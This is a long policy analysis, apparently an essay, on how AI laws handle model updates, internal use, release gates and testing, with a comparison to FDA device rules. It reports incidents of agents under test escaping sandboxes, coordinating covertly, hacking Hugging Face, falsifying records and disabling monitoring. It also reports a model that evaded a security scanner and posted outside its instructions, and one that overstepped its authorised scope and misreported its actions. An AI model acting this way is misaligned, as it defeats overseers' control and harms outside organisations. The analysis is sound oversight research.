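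| Version | Score | Rise since the previous version | Rise since the last fully tested version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 40 | Fully tested | Fully tested |
| Update 1 | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| Update 2 | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| Update 3 | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| Update 4 | 52 | 3 | 12: new full test before it ships |
| Update 5 | 55 | 3 | 3 |
| Update 6 | 58 | 3 | 6 |

If the company compares each update with the version before it, the rise is always 3 points and no update is material. Alder ends up 18 points above the version in its system card, nearly twice the company's limit, and nobody has reassessed it. If the company compares each update with the last fully tested version, the fourth update exceeds the limit. The company then runs a full assessment at 52 points, and that version becomes the new baseline. It does one extra full assessment instead of one for each of the six updates, and users never get a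 version 10 or more points above the last one it fully assessed.

The second method also copes better with unreliable tests. If a score can vary by 3 points from one run to the next, the company can't distinguish the effect of one small update from chance, but a 12-point rise above the baseline stands out. The company must still run the short test on every update, with the tools, system prompt and computing power that users will get. Only a full assessment should reset the baseline, because if every short test reset it, small increases could again add up unnoticed.

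The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds" for models that learn in use, with an automatic new evaluation if a model moves too far from its evaluated state. Anthropic's 2024 policy compared a new model with the last one that had a full assessment, though it measured the difference mainly by effective compute. None of the American state laws specifies which earlier version a developer should use for comparison. Any such comparison still depends on testing for the right danger. For example, GPT-4o's score on a cyberattack test would not have changed when the model became sycophantic.

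### The case against retesting every update

Many updates change little. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusals and harmful answers vary less within a family of models than between families, even over several generations. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the smaller models' rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 6.6% to 8.6%, and harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. On that evidence, a single version represents its family reasonably well. But the comparison used a test of toxic language, and the result may not hold for dangerous abilities, which grow as models improve.

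Full assessments are also slow. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. At that pace, assessing GPT-4o's five major updates one after another would have taken OpenAI about 20 weeks of testing in a year. Companies would probably respond by releasing fewer, larger updates, which make it harder to find the cause when something goes wrong.

Delaying an update for a full assessment does most harm when the update is a repair. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt on the same day it concluded that the model was misbehaving. If it had needed a full assessment first, the repair would have waited until late May. A newly discovered way around a model's safeguards would also stay open while the tests ran. If developers compare each version with the last fully tested one, they can return to that version without a new test. For other repairs, a rule could let the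 developer release first and test afterwards.

Repairs to a released model still need some checking. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the code that selects each word of an answer, to fix a known fault. They also removed an older workaround that they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, and the repair exposed users to it.

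## Risks that arise before release

Customers noticed many of the faulty updates described so far, and their complaints prompted the developers to look for the cause. A model that only its developer uses has no customers to complain. If it causes harm or someone steals it before release, duties that start at release do not yet apply.

### The danger of possessing a model

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised safety policies that relied mainly on testing before launch, an approach METR had followed in its own earlier work. Such testing makes sense for cars and children's toys, which mostly endanger the people who use them. METR argued that a powerful AI model can also endanger the public while its developer is only storing it or using it in-house.

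One danger is theft, which Anthropic's 2023 policy gave as a reason to test during training. METR added that training is harder to undo than use. Taking a model off the market ends the risk from customers' use, but a company that stops training a model still has weights that someone could steal.

Employees could also misuse a model before anyone has tested it. METR thought the public would probably not want a few people to decide in secret how to use a very powerful system. And a model might pursue goals that nobody intended. Working as an agent inside the company, it could sabotage AI research, copy its own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it, even during training.

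METR supported testing before release, which it considered probably necessary to stop outsiders from misusing models. It also wanted companies to test earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, to secure the weights of their existing models before developing more powerful ones, and to publish how they make decisions about unreleased models. METR had no incident to cite at the time, so readers had to judge how likely such incidents were.

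### Three gaps in the rules

A year later, Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, the California and New York acts and the bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. They found three gaps that could let a model used only internally escape oversight.

The first risk is unclear scope. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would oblige every developer of an advanced system to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. But its ban on deployment without compliance applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore breach the duty to take part and run a powerful model internally for years, and the ban would not apply. The state acts have the same gap because they do not define "extensively".

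The second gap is that developers assess a model at one point in time, and it can change afterward. Customers want stable versions, which gives a company some reason to limit changes to a model it sells, but that pressure is weaker for a model used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper describe a system that its developer assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March its abilities may be very different, although no single change seemed worth reporting. Staff can also split one assessed model into several variants, each of which then develops separately. The contrast with products on sale is less sharp than their paper suggests, since companies often change those without notice too, but outsiders can at least test a product on sale.

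The third gap is that regulators cannot see internal systems. To demand documents about a model, a regulator must know that a company has a model the law covers, but only the company knows how much computing it used, what the model can do and how staff use it. Neither New York's register nor the safety framework that the AI Office receives before release describes what a company's internal models can do. Illinois's yearly audits, which the paper predates, should narrow this gap a little.

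They also argue that if a company uses its best model internally to design the next one, decisions that nobody outside can examine help determine what reaches the market and when.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to training runs in May and June. OpenAI had meant many of the agents in those runs to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online. On 4 July, their activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI blocked some of the routes they had used, rebuilt the service and resumed its tests, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

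The test measured how well models could exploit software flaws. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Some agents looked for solutions on other companies' computers, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company realised the next day that its agents were responsible.

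Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI (2026) first called it a "pre-release model" but explained a week later that it had never intended to release it. No outsider had access, so the release duties in the American state acts did not apply to the model. OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, but the break-in happened a few weeks before the AI Office could enforce the EU's rules.

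A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the agents had rebuilt their message board and two days before they entered Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, treats Sol's involvement as the more natural reason for OpenAI to have reported the incident to the AI Office, because it is uncertain whether the EU's rules cover models that stay inside a company. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, and OpenAI did not report that incident.

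If Sol counts as a frontier model, California's release duty also applied to it and required a report on its risks by 9 July. But that duty does not regulate how a company runs its tests before or after that date. The state's separate duty to report incidents probably did not help either, since nobody was hurt. Some agents falsified records of their own actions, so the category for deceptive models might fit, but LawAI thinks a developer cannot judge with confidence whether an incident meets that category's test of increased catastrophic risk.

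The clearest support for METR's view is the difference in safeguards between released models and models under test. OpenAI had deliberately left some protections off to measure what the models could do without them. It later found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also did not use the automated monitors it runs elsewhere, which read a model's written reasoning, on these tests. It estimates that the current version of those monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

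The incident is weaker support for METR's case for two other reasons. First, the agents' written reasoning was mostly about getting through the test, and OpenAI did not report any attempt to steal weights or sabotage research for its own sake. Second, the test itself created the danger. Companies that followed METR's advice to test earlier would run more tests like this one, which would help only if the tests were better contained, though METR also recommended more internal monitoring.

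### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of them, affecting three organisations. In each of the six, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it actually had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment.

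Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of one company's data. In all four of its runs, its written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, but it continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers during the roughly one hour it was online. A third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic suggests that newer models may behave better in this respect, but cautions against drawing conclusions from three cases.

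No release duty applied to the research model. Opus 4.7 was on sale by late April, and Mythos 5 has a system card, but Anthropic dates the earliest breaches only to April and does not date each run, so outsiders can't tell whether customers already had access to either model when the breaches occurred. The timing makes little difference under the state acts, because they do not regulate how tests are conducted, and letting a contractor evaluate a model does not count as deployment. It could matter in the EU, where the provider of a model already on the market clearly has a duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

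These breaches are strong evidence for Kwon and Casper's third gap. Hugging Face had detected its intruders, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Regulators would probably never have learned of the breaches if Anthropic had not searched its own records.

### A pause in internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a problem with a general-purpose model that a small number of the company's staff were using. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in mathematics. When its environment blocked an action, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models would usually stop and return to the user.

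In one case, OpenAI asked the model to find a faster way to train a small language model, the aim of a public contest, and to post the result only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The contest's instructions told entrants to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions instead, and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions that should have stopped it. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own record-breaking entries. In another case, the model split up a login credential and reassembled it later so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

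OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these failures. The company paused access and wrote new tests based on them. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. It then restored limited access. OpenAI had not released the model, so no release duty applied and the release rules did not require the pause. California's rules on internal use may still have required a confidential summary if the company assessed the model for catastrophic risk.

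### One model, several releases

Between internal use and general release, a company may open a model to one group of users at a time, with different safeguards for each. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, reached users this way.

In August, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company applied its strictest internal controls to Astra and kept a significant number of workloads paused until it had moved them to safer environments. In its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI described how it would give outsiders access to the model.

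| Group | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | From 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review; early versions | Before September, under the strictest research controls |
| Selected organisations | Partners that maintain important software, for defensive security work only | From 3 September |
| General public | No access | Paying ChatGPT users and software developers, planned for the following days; refuses advanced hacking requests |
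| Approved security users | Only the partners above | Looser limits on security work, through a programme called Daybreak |

Mythos Preview was released only to a small group, so a duty that started at general release would never have applied to it. Astra arguably had three releases: to the first organisations, to the public, and to security users with looser limits. Under California's act it probably had only one, on 3 September, provided that the first organisations got it mainly for their own use, because opening a model to more outsiders does not make it a new model.

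The third step is the most doubtful. The filters that block hacking requests are separate from the weights, so loosening the filters for some customers is probably not a substantial modification under the state acts. Yet doing so may change what those customers can do far more than another round of training would. The EU's Code handles this better in principle, because looser limits can be a reason to update the Model Report.

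Staged release has safety benefits, because a company can watch how a few organisations use a model and stop before everyone has it. A release trigger may discourage it slightly, since a developer owes the same report for its first outside customer as for a worldwide launch. A company that isn't ready to write the report can describe the early customers as testers, or keep the model to itself. When OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, it avoided any duty to publish a release report on it, unless outsiders already had the model for their own use.

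### Replies in favour of waiting for release

Supporters of a release trigger can reply that a company has far fewer staff than customers, and that it knows who its staff are, can record what they do and can dismiss them. A fault in a released product can also reach far more people than a fault in an internal one. OpenAI's pause is good evidence for this reply. Because the company had limited and monitored the use of its long-running model, it found the failures, withdrew the model and improved the safeguards. It reported no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access.

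Knowing who the users are helps less when a model does something dangerous unprompted, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Monitoring also works only where a company switches it on and staff pass on what they see. One OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and getting online in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant this was. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) cites the state's complaint, which says OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

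That lawsuit supports another reply, that ordinary law already covers harm that occurs before release. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of failing to secure and monitor its tests. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and neither claim depends on whether the company had released a model. In an earlier statement, quoted in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, he argued that developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks during "model testing and development" as well as afterwards. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has decided the case yet, and such lawsuits usually come after the damage.

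The hardest objection to regulating internal use is that it is difficult to define. Kwon and Casper accept that the same work can be both use and development. If an engineer asks a model to fix the code that will train its successor, she is relying on the model and also learning how well it works. A broad rule would burden ordinary research, but a broad research exemption would let a company exempt almost anything by calling it research.

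The burden depends on what the duty requires. If Alder's developer made a new internal version every week and a law required 20 business days of testing before staff could use each one, staff would always be working with a model about a month old, four versions behind the latest. Duties to monitor a model and isolate it from other systems would delay research much less. Disclosure also has a drawback, as METR acknowledged, because a secret model is somewhat harder to steal.

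OpenAI's response suggests that companies can write workable rules without deciding what counts as research. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company still judges which models are that capable, and it reports that its new security work has brought significant costs and delays to research. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026), a commentator's blog post, reports that on 22 August OpenAI asked the state to extend the act to monitoring during training and evaluation. OpenAI had opposed the act before it passed.

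## What a release deadline does to testing

If a company must finish its safety work before it can launch a model, the deadline may affect how well it does that work. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that blocking a launch until the company meets a requirement has large drawbacks. He wrote mainly about disclosure duties, but thought the reasoning applied to other safety requirements and to voluntary practices.

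### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt points out that AI companies already hurry to launch their models, and that launches are complicated. If one unfinished task is holding up a launch, managers will press staff to finish it on time, even if the quality suffers. The deadline also makes poor use of safety researchers, who have to do the work in a short burst.

Greenblatt also thinks safety checks at release protect against the smaller part of the danger, because most of the risk from AI probably comes from internal use. By the time a company releases a model, in his view, staff have very likely been using it and a thief could already have taken it. A rule that singles out release suggests that a model is safe until then. He worries that even people who know this is wrong will start to act as if it were true, because the company's safety procedures all lead up to the launch.

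Finally, a testing requirement that applies at release is an awkward way to get information about models that a company never releases. This matters most if a company's internal models are much more capable than the ones it sells, for example by more than a year of progress at the 2025 pace. Greenblatt thinks such a gap could come from growing secrecy or from AI systems that speed up AI research.

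He doesn't claim that tying duties to release is clearly a mistake. Companies already test models and publish cards at launch, so it is easier to add a requirement to that routine than to create a new one, and the alternatives may be too hard to establish. He would prefer quarterly reports, or reports due within about a month of a release, but admits that neither ensures that a company reports on a model before that model becomes dangerous. A gate before internal use would solve this in principle, but he expects that it would make the rush worse and that companies would resist disclosing unreleased models.

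Greenblatt's preferred schedule uses test results from one model as evidence about the next. That is reasonable if progress is gradual and the safeguards have some margin. He suggests that safeguards should be good enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally six. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, companies could not keep such a margin and would have to report more often.

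### How long testers have had

Testers have been rushed. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023, but gave testers only days with o3, a reasoning model it released in 2025. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, whose title quotes a current tester, puts some test periods at less than a week. Both articles relay the same Financial Times investigation, so they don't corroborate each other. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the investigation drew on eight people familiar with the testing. Better automation could explain part of the drop in testing time, but the newspaper's sources also described the tests as less thorough.

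*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave outside evaluators one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the paper, a short period is enough for basic prompting, which can uncover obvious weaknesses. With longer access, evaluators can design tests for the particular model and repeat them often enough to get statistically reliable results.

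Testers need to repeat tests because models are inconsistent. Suppose Alder could complete a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten. If testers had time for only five attempts, there would be a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that all five failed and Alder looked harmless. With 50 attempts, the chance would be about 0.5%.

Giving testers more time creates a different problem, because the model may change during testing. If Alder's developer allowed the 20 business days that the EU's Code suggests, tests for the general release on day 90 would have to start around day 62. If the developer kept training Alder until day 83, the testers would have spent three weeks on versions that no customer would get. If they waited for the final version, they would have one week. Freezing the model for four weeks would avoid both problems, but the developer would then have to delay improvements or the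 launch.

These accounts support Greenblatt's premise that companies hurry, but they do not show that tying legal duties to release makes them hurry more. None of the release duties in California, New York, Illinois or the EU applied when OpenAI tested o3. Its testers were short of time because OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors. The first legal duties did not visibly help either. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, after the EU's duties had begun to apply, and gave its outside evaluators a week, as before. However, the AI Office could not yet impose fines, and the week given to outsiders does not show how long Anthropic's own staff spent testing.

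The best evidence for 2026 concerns the volume of testing. After the Hugging Face break-in, a group of state attorneys general quoted a press report in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). In that report, four people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company ran several evaluations at once, at high speed, and that these produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. A launch date was probably not the main cause, since most of the July attack came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

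A gate can also influence what testers conclude. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, under which a model that crossed certain thresholds could have forced the company to slow down. He later said that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. Gallagher relays his account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. This pressure comes from what happens to the company after a bad result, so a quarterly test that could halt a product would create it too.

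A law could reduce the rush by specifying how long tests must last, so that a company gains nothing by starting them late. The EU's Code comes close with its 20 business days. California's act requires only a document, which staff can write faster if they test less.

### Cards that came late or never

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published a six-page card a week later. Fortune reported that the governance expert Kevin Bankston called it "meager".

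Google called the claim that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" because the model was still a preview. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promises a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series becomes generally available. It also promises separate, regular reports on dangerous abilities, which is close to what Greenblatt recommends. In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. The company told Fortune (2025) that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), had checked the model. That may well be true, but Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, had pointed out that without a model card nobody outside Google could know whether it had run any safety tests.

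OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson explained to TechCrunch that it "is not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025). OpenAI reported some safety results later, when it added the model to ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat, GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 for resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety rules), but only 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test called StrongReject, behind o3 and GPT-4o-mini. Developers who built products on the model before then would have wanted to know about the second result.

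Both companies had made voluntary promises, with no penalty for breaking them. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how companies would behave under a law, but they show that a promise to publish was not enough to delay a launch.

A card that appears on time can still contain errors. On 22 September, 19 days after the rollout of GPT-6 Astra began, OpenAI (2026) corrected some of the model's health benchmark results because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. It also updated some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend. A final deadline before launch would not have caught the error, but a duty to keep the card accurate afterwards would have required OpenAI to correct it.

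### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the act taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had launched without them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so OpenAI broke the law if the Midas Project is right.

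In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's reply. The company said its framework required the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

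The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule out that autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the launch. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. Gallagher reports that the blogger Zvi and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed with Calvin.

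The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office sued over the Hugging Face break-in in November, and the title page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not cite SB 53.

The dispute partly supports both sides of the argument over gates. OpenAI settled the meaning of its own safety rule in the system card it published with the product, which is the kind of last-minute work that Greenblatt predicts. But outsiders could challenge that decision within days only because OpenAI had to explain itself at launch. If OpenAI had made the same decision about an internal model, the Midas Project would not have had a system card to examine.

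### Labels that avoid the trigger

When duties depend on a release, a company can try to avoid them by, for example, calling the model unfinished. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, notes that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* mentions Gemini 2.0 Pro only in a footnote, which says it was released "as an experimental model only". The company decides when the experimental stage ends, and people can use the model in the meantime.

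A developer can also present a new model as part of an old one. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. This is plausible, but longer reasoning can also raise scores a great deal, and Google has not confirmed it.

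A company can also claim that a rule was not meant for a particular kind of model. xAI's framework barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, a week after publishing that rule and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

The state acts remove some of these excuses. In California, a model counts as deployed if even one customer can use it, so previews count too. A company also can't claim that its model isn't a frontier model because better ones exist, since California's SB 53 defines the term by computing operations. GPT-4.1 would have needed a report under SB 53 if it had passed 10^26 operations, whatever OpenAI called it.

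A company still has two possible excuses. Calling a model "experimental" might help it argue that people have access mainly to evaluate the model, which the act exempts. It can also decide that a point version, such as a move from 3.0 to 3.1, is an existing model with insubstantial changes. Nobody outside Google can tell from the label whether the Deep Think update was a deployment. It would have been a new deployment if Gallagher is right and the new model was above the threshold, but probably not a deployment at all if Google is right.

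Several models can also legitimately share a document. In September 2026, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to GPT-6 Astra's card as appendices, and it later added dots, a product made up of agents that run on Astra. California lets a company publish its report as part of a larger document, so sharing a card matters less than whether each appendix contains results for its own model.

### What the gate gives a regulator

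Outsiders notice when a document due at release is missing. Journalists noticed within a day that GPT-4.1 had no card, and Nolan and Kahn reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro's was missing about two weeks after its launch. Outsiders would not notice a late confidential summary of internal risks, because only the state knows when to expect it.

A gate also lets a regulator get a company's attention without a subpoena, because the regulator can hold up the launch. A developer that wants to launch next week has a strong reason to answer questions this week, and that reason disappears after the launch. The California Attorney General complains of slow answers after a launch. The state alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with published material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the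 office.

The leverage of a release requirement depends on what a company loses by ignoring it. Early in 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day. If postponing a launch by one day reduced that day's revenue by 2%, the delay would cost about $1.1 million, slightly more than California's maximum penalty for a violation. A company that considered only the money would launch on time and pay the fine for the missing report. At the same revenue, the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act would be $600 million, about as much as a year and a half of such delays would cost. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the penalty would be at least $1 million for every day of violation, so it would keep growing until the company complied.

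Strict release requirements do harm if they persuade companies to keep their best models for themselves. OpenAI's leaders have argued that broad access makes the world safer. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Sam Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare society's adaptation to AI with the seat belts and traffic laws that made cars safe enough for general use. OpenAI benefits from this argument because it sells access, but the argument could still be right. Software companies can fix flaws sooner if they have the tools that attackers will eventually get.

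### Weights that anyone can download

The case for a gate is strongest for models whose weights the developer publishes. A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it, add filters, ban users and watch for misuse. Once other people have copies of the weights, the developer can do none of this. Google updated the model card for its downloadable Gemma 3 model in August 2025, but it could not update the copies people already had.

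Greenblatt's preferred timing therefore works less well for downloadable weights. Suppose a company publishes weights on day 0 and, following his schedule, reports a month later that the model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. If the company only hosted the model, it could restrict access the same day. Nobody could recall the published weights, so the report could only warn people. Frequent reports on earlier models could still help, since they might persuade the company not to publish the next set of weights.

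Testers also have to assume that people who download a model may remove its refusals, which takes little computing. Tests with the safeguards intact therefore reveal little about what those people could do with it. To be useful, a test has to follow a determined attempt to strip the safeguards, and it has to happen before release. The state acts require only the same report for a downloadable model as for a hosted one, with no waiting period in which anyone could object. A legislator who wanted only one strict pre-release check would have good reason to apply it to downloadable models.

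### The launch OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming product. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and telling them what it had done. She also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

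According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and misreported its actions. But it had become less likely to slack off when a task got difficult. OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that reliably stopped where it should.

The comparison with the previous model seems to have mattered in OpenAI's decision to scrap the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations, and calls it rare for a major developer to shelve a model on safety grounds. The choice of tests still affects which models pass. OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting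 its authorised scope. Britain's AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and OpenAI had released it anyway.

This is good evidence that a pre-launch check can stop even a scheduled launch. Managers cancelled the release over an unwelcome test result the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. It is only one case, though, and the public hears about cancelled launches more often than about doubtful ones that went ahead. Shelving the release also did not oblige OpenAI to stop using the model internally.

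There is no public evidence that a law caused the decision. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations under SB 53, none of which requires a company to withhold an unsafe model. The act could have blocked the launch only indirectly, if OpenAI's own framework had ruled it out. The EU's Code, which OpenAI has signed, is a more plausible cause because it bars companies from releasing models whose risks they find unacceptable. But Jain's published explanation refers to the company's own standard and mentions neither the act nor the Code.

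Legal pressure may still have contributed. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). By early September 2026 he was investigating the company, so a launch that went wrong would have been unusually damaging. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did.

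## How medical device regulators handle products that change

Medical device law also starts from release. In the United States, a manufacturer must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell most devices that carry real risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. AI software often changes after release, so the FDA has had to deal with the same problem as the regulators of frontier models, but it has stronger powers. It can refuse a release or order a study years after release, and since 2022 federal law has explicitly let it approve changes before the manufacturer makes them.

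### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I covers low-risk items such as bandages, class II covers moderate-risk devices, and class III covers devices that support life or could seriously injure people, such as artificial heart valves. Manufacturers in every class have basic duties, such as listing their devices with the FDA and reporting injuries. Most must also run a quality system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and changing products. How much the FDA checks a device before sale depends mainly on its class.

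A class II device usually needs clearance under section 510(k) of the federal device law. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device already legally on sale. The FDA compares the intended use, technology and test results of the two. For example, a company that makes software to flag possible fractures on X-rays could choose a rival's fracture software as the predicate and show that its own finds about as many fractures with about as many false alarms. The company would not normally have to run a clinical trial to find out whether patients did better.

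A class III device usually needs premarket approval (PMA). The manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials, and cannot rely on its similarity to an earlier product. A third route, De Novo classification, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate. Once the FDA has authorised a device this way, later products can use it as their predicate.

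Nearly all AI devices authorised by the FDA have used the 510(k) pathway. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 691 authorised up to 2023, of which 668 used 510(k), 20 used De Novo and three used PMA. Only six of the 691 had a reported randomised clinical trial. The Congressional Research Service puts the total at about 1,450 by June 2026, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

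### When a change needs a new submission

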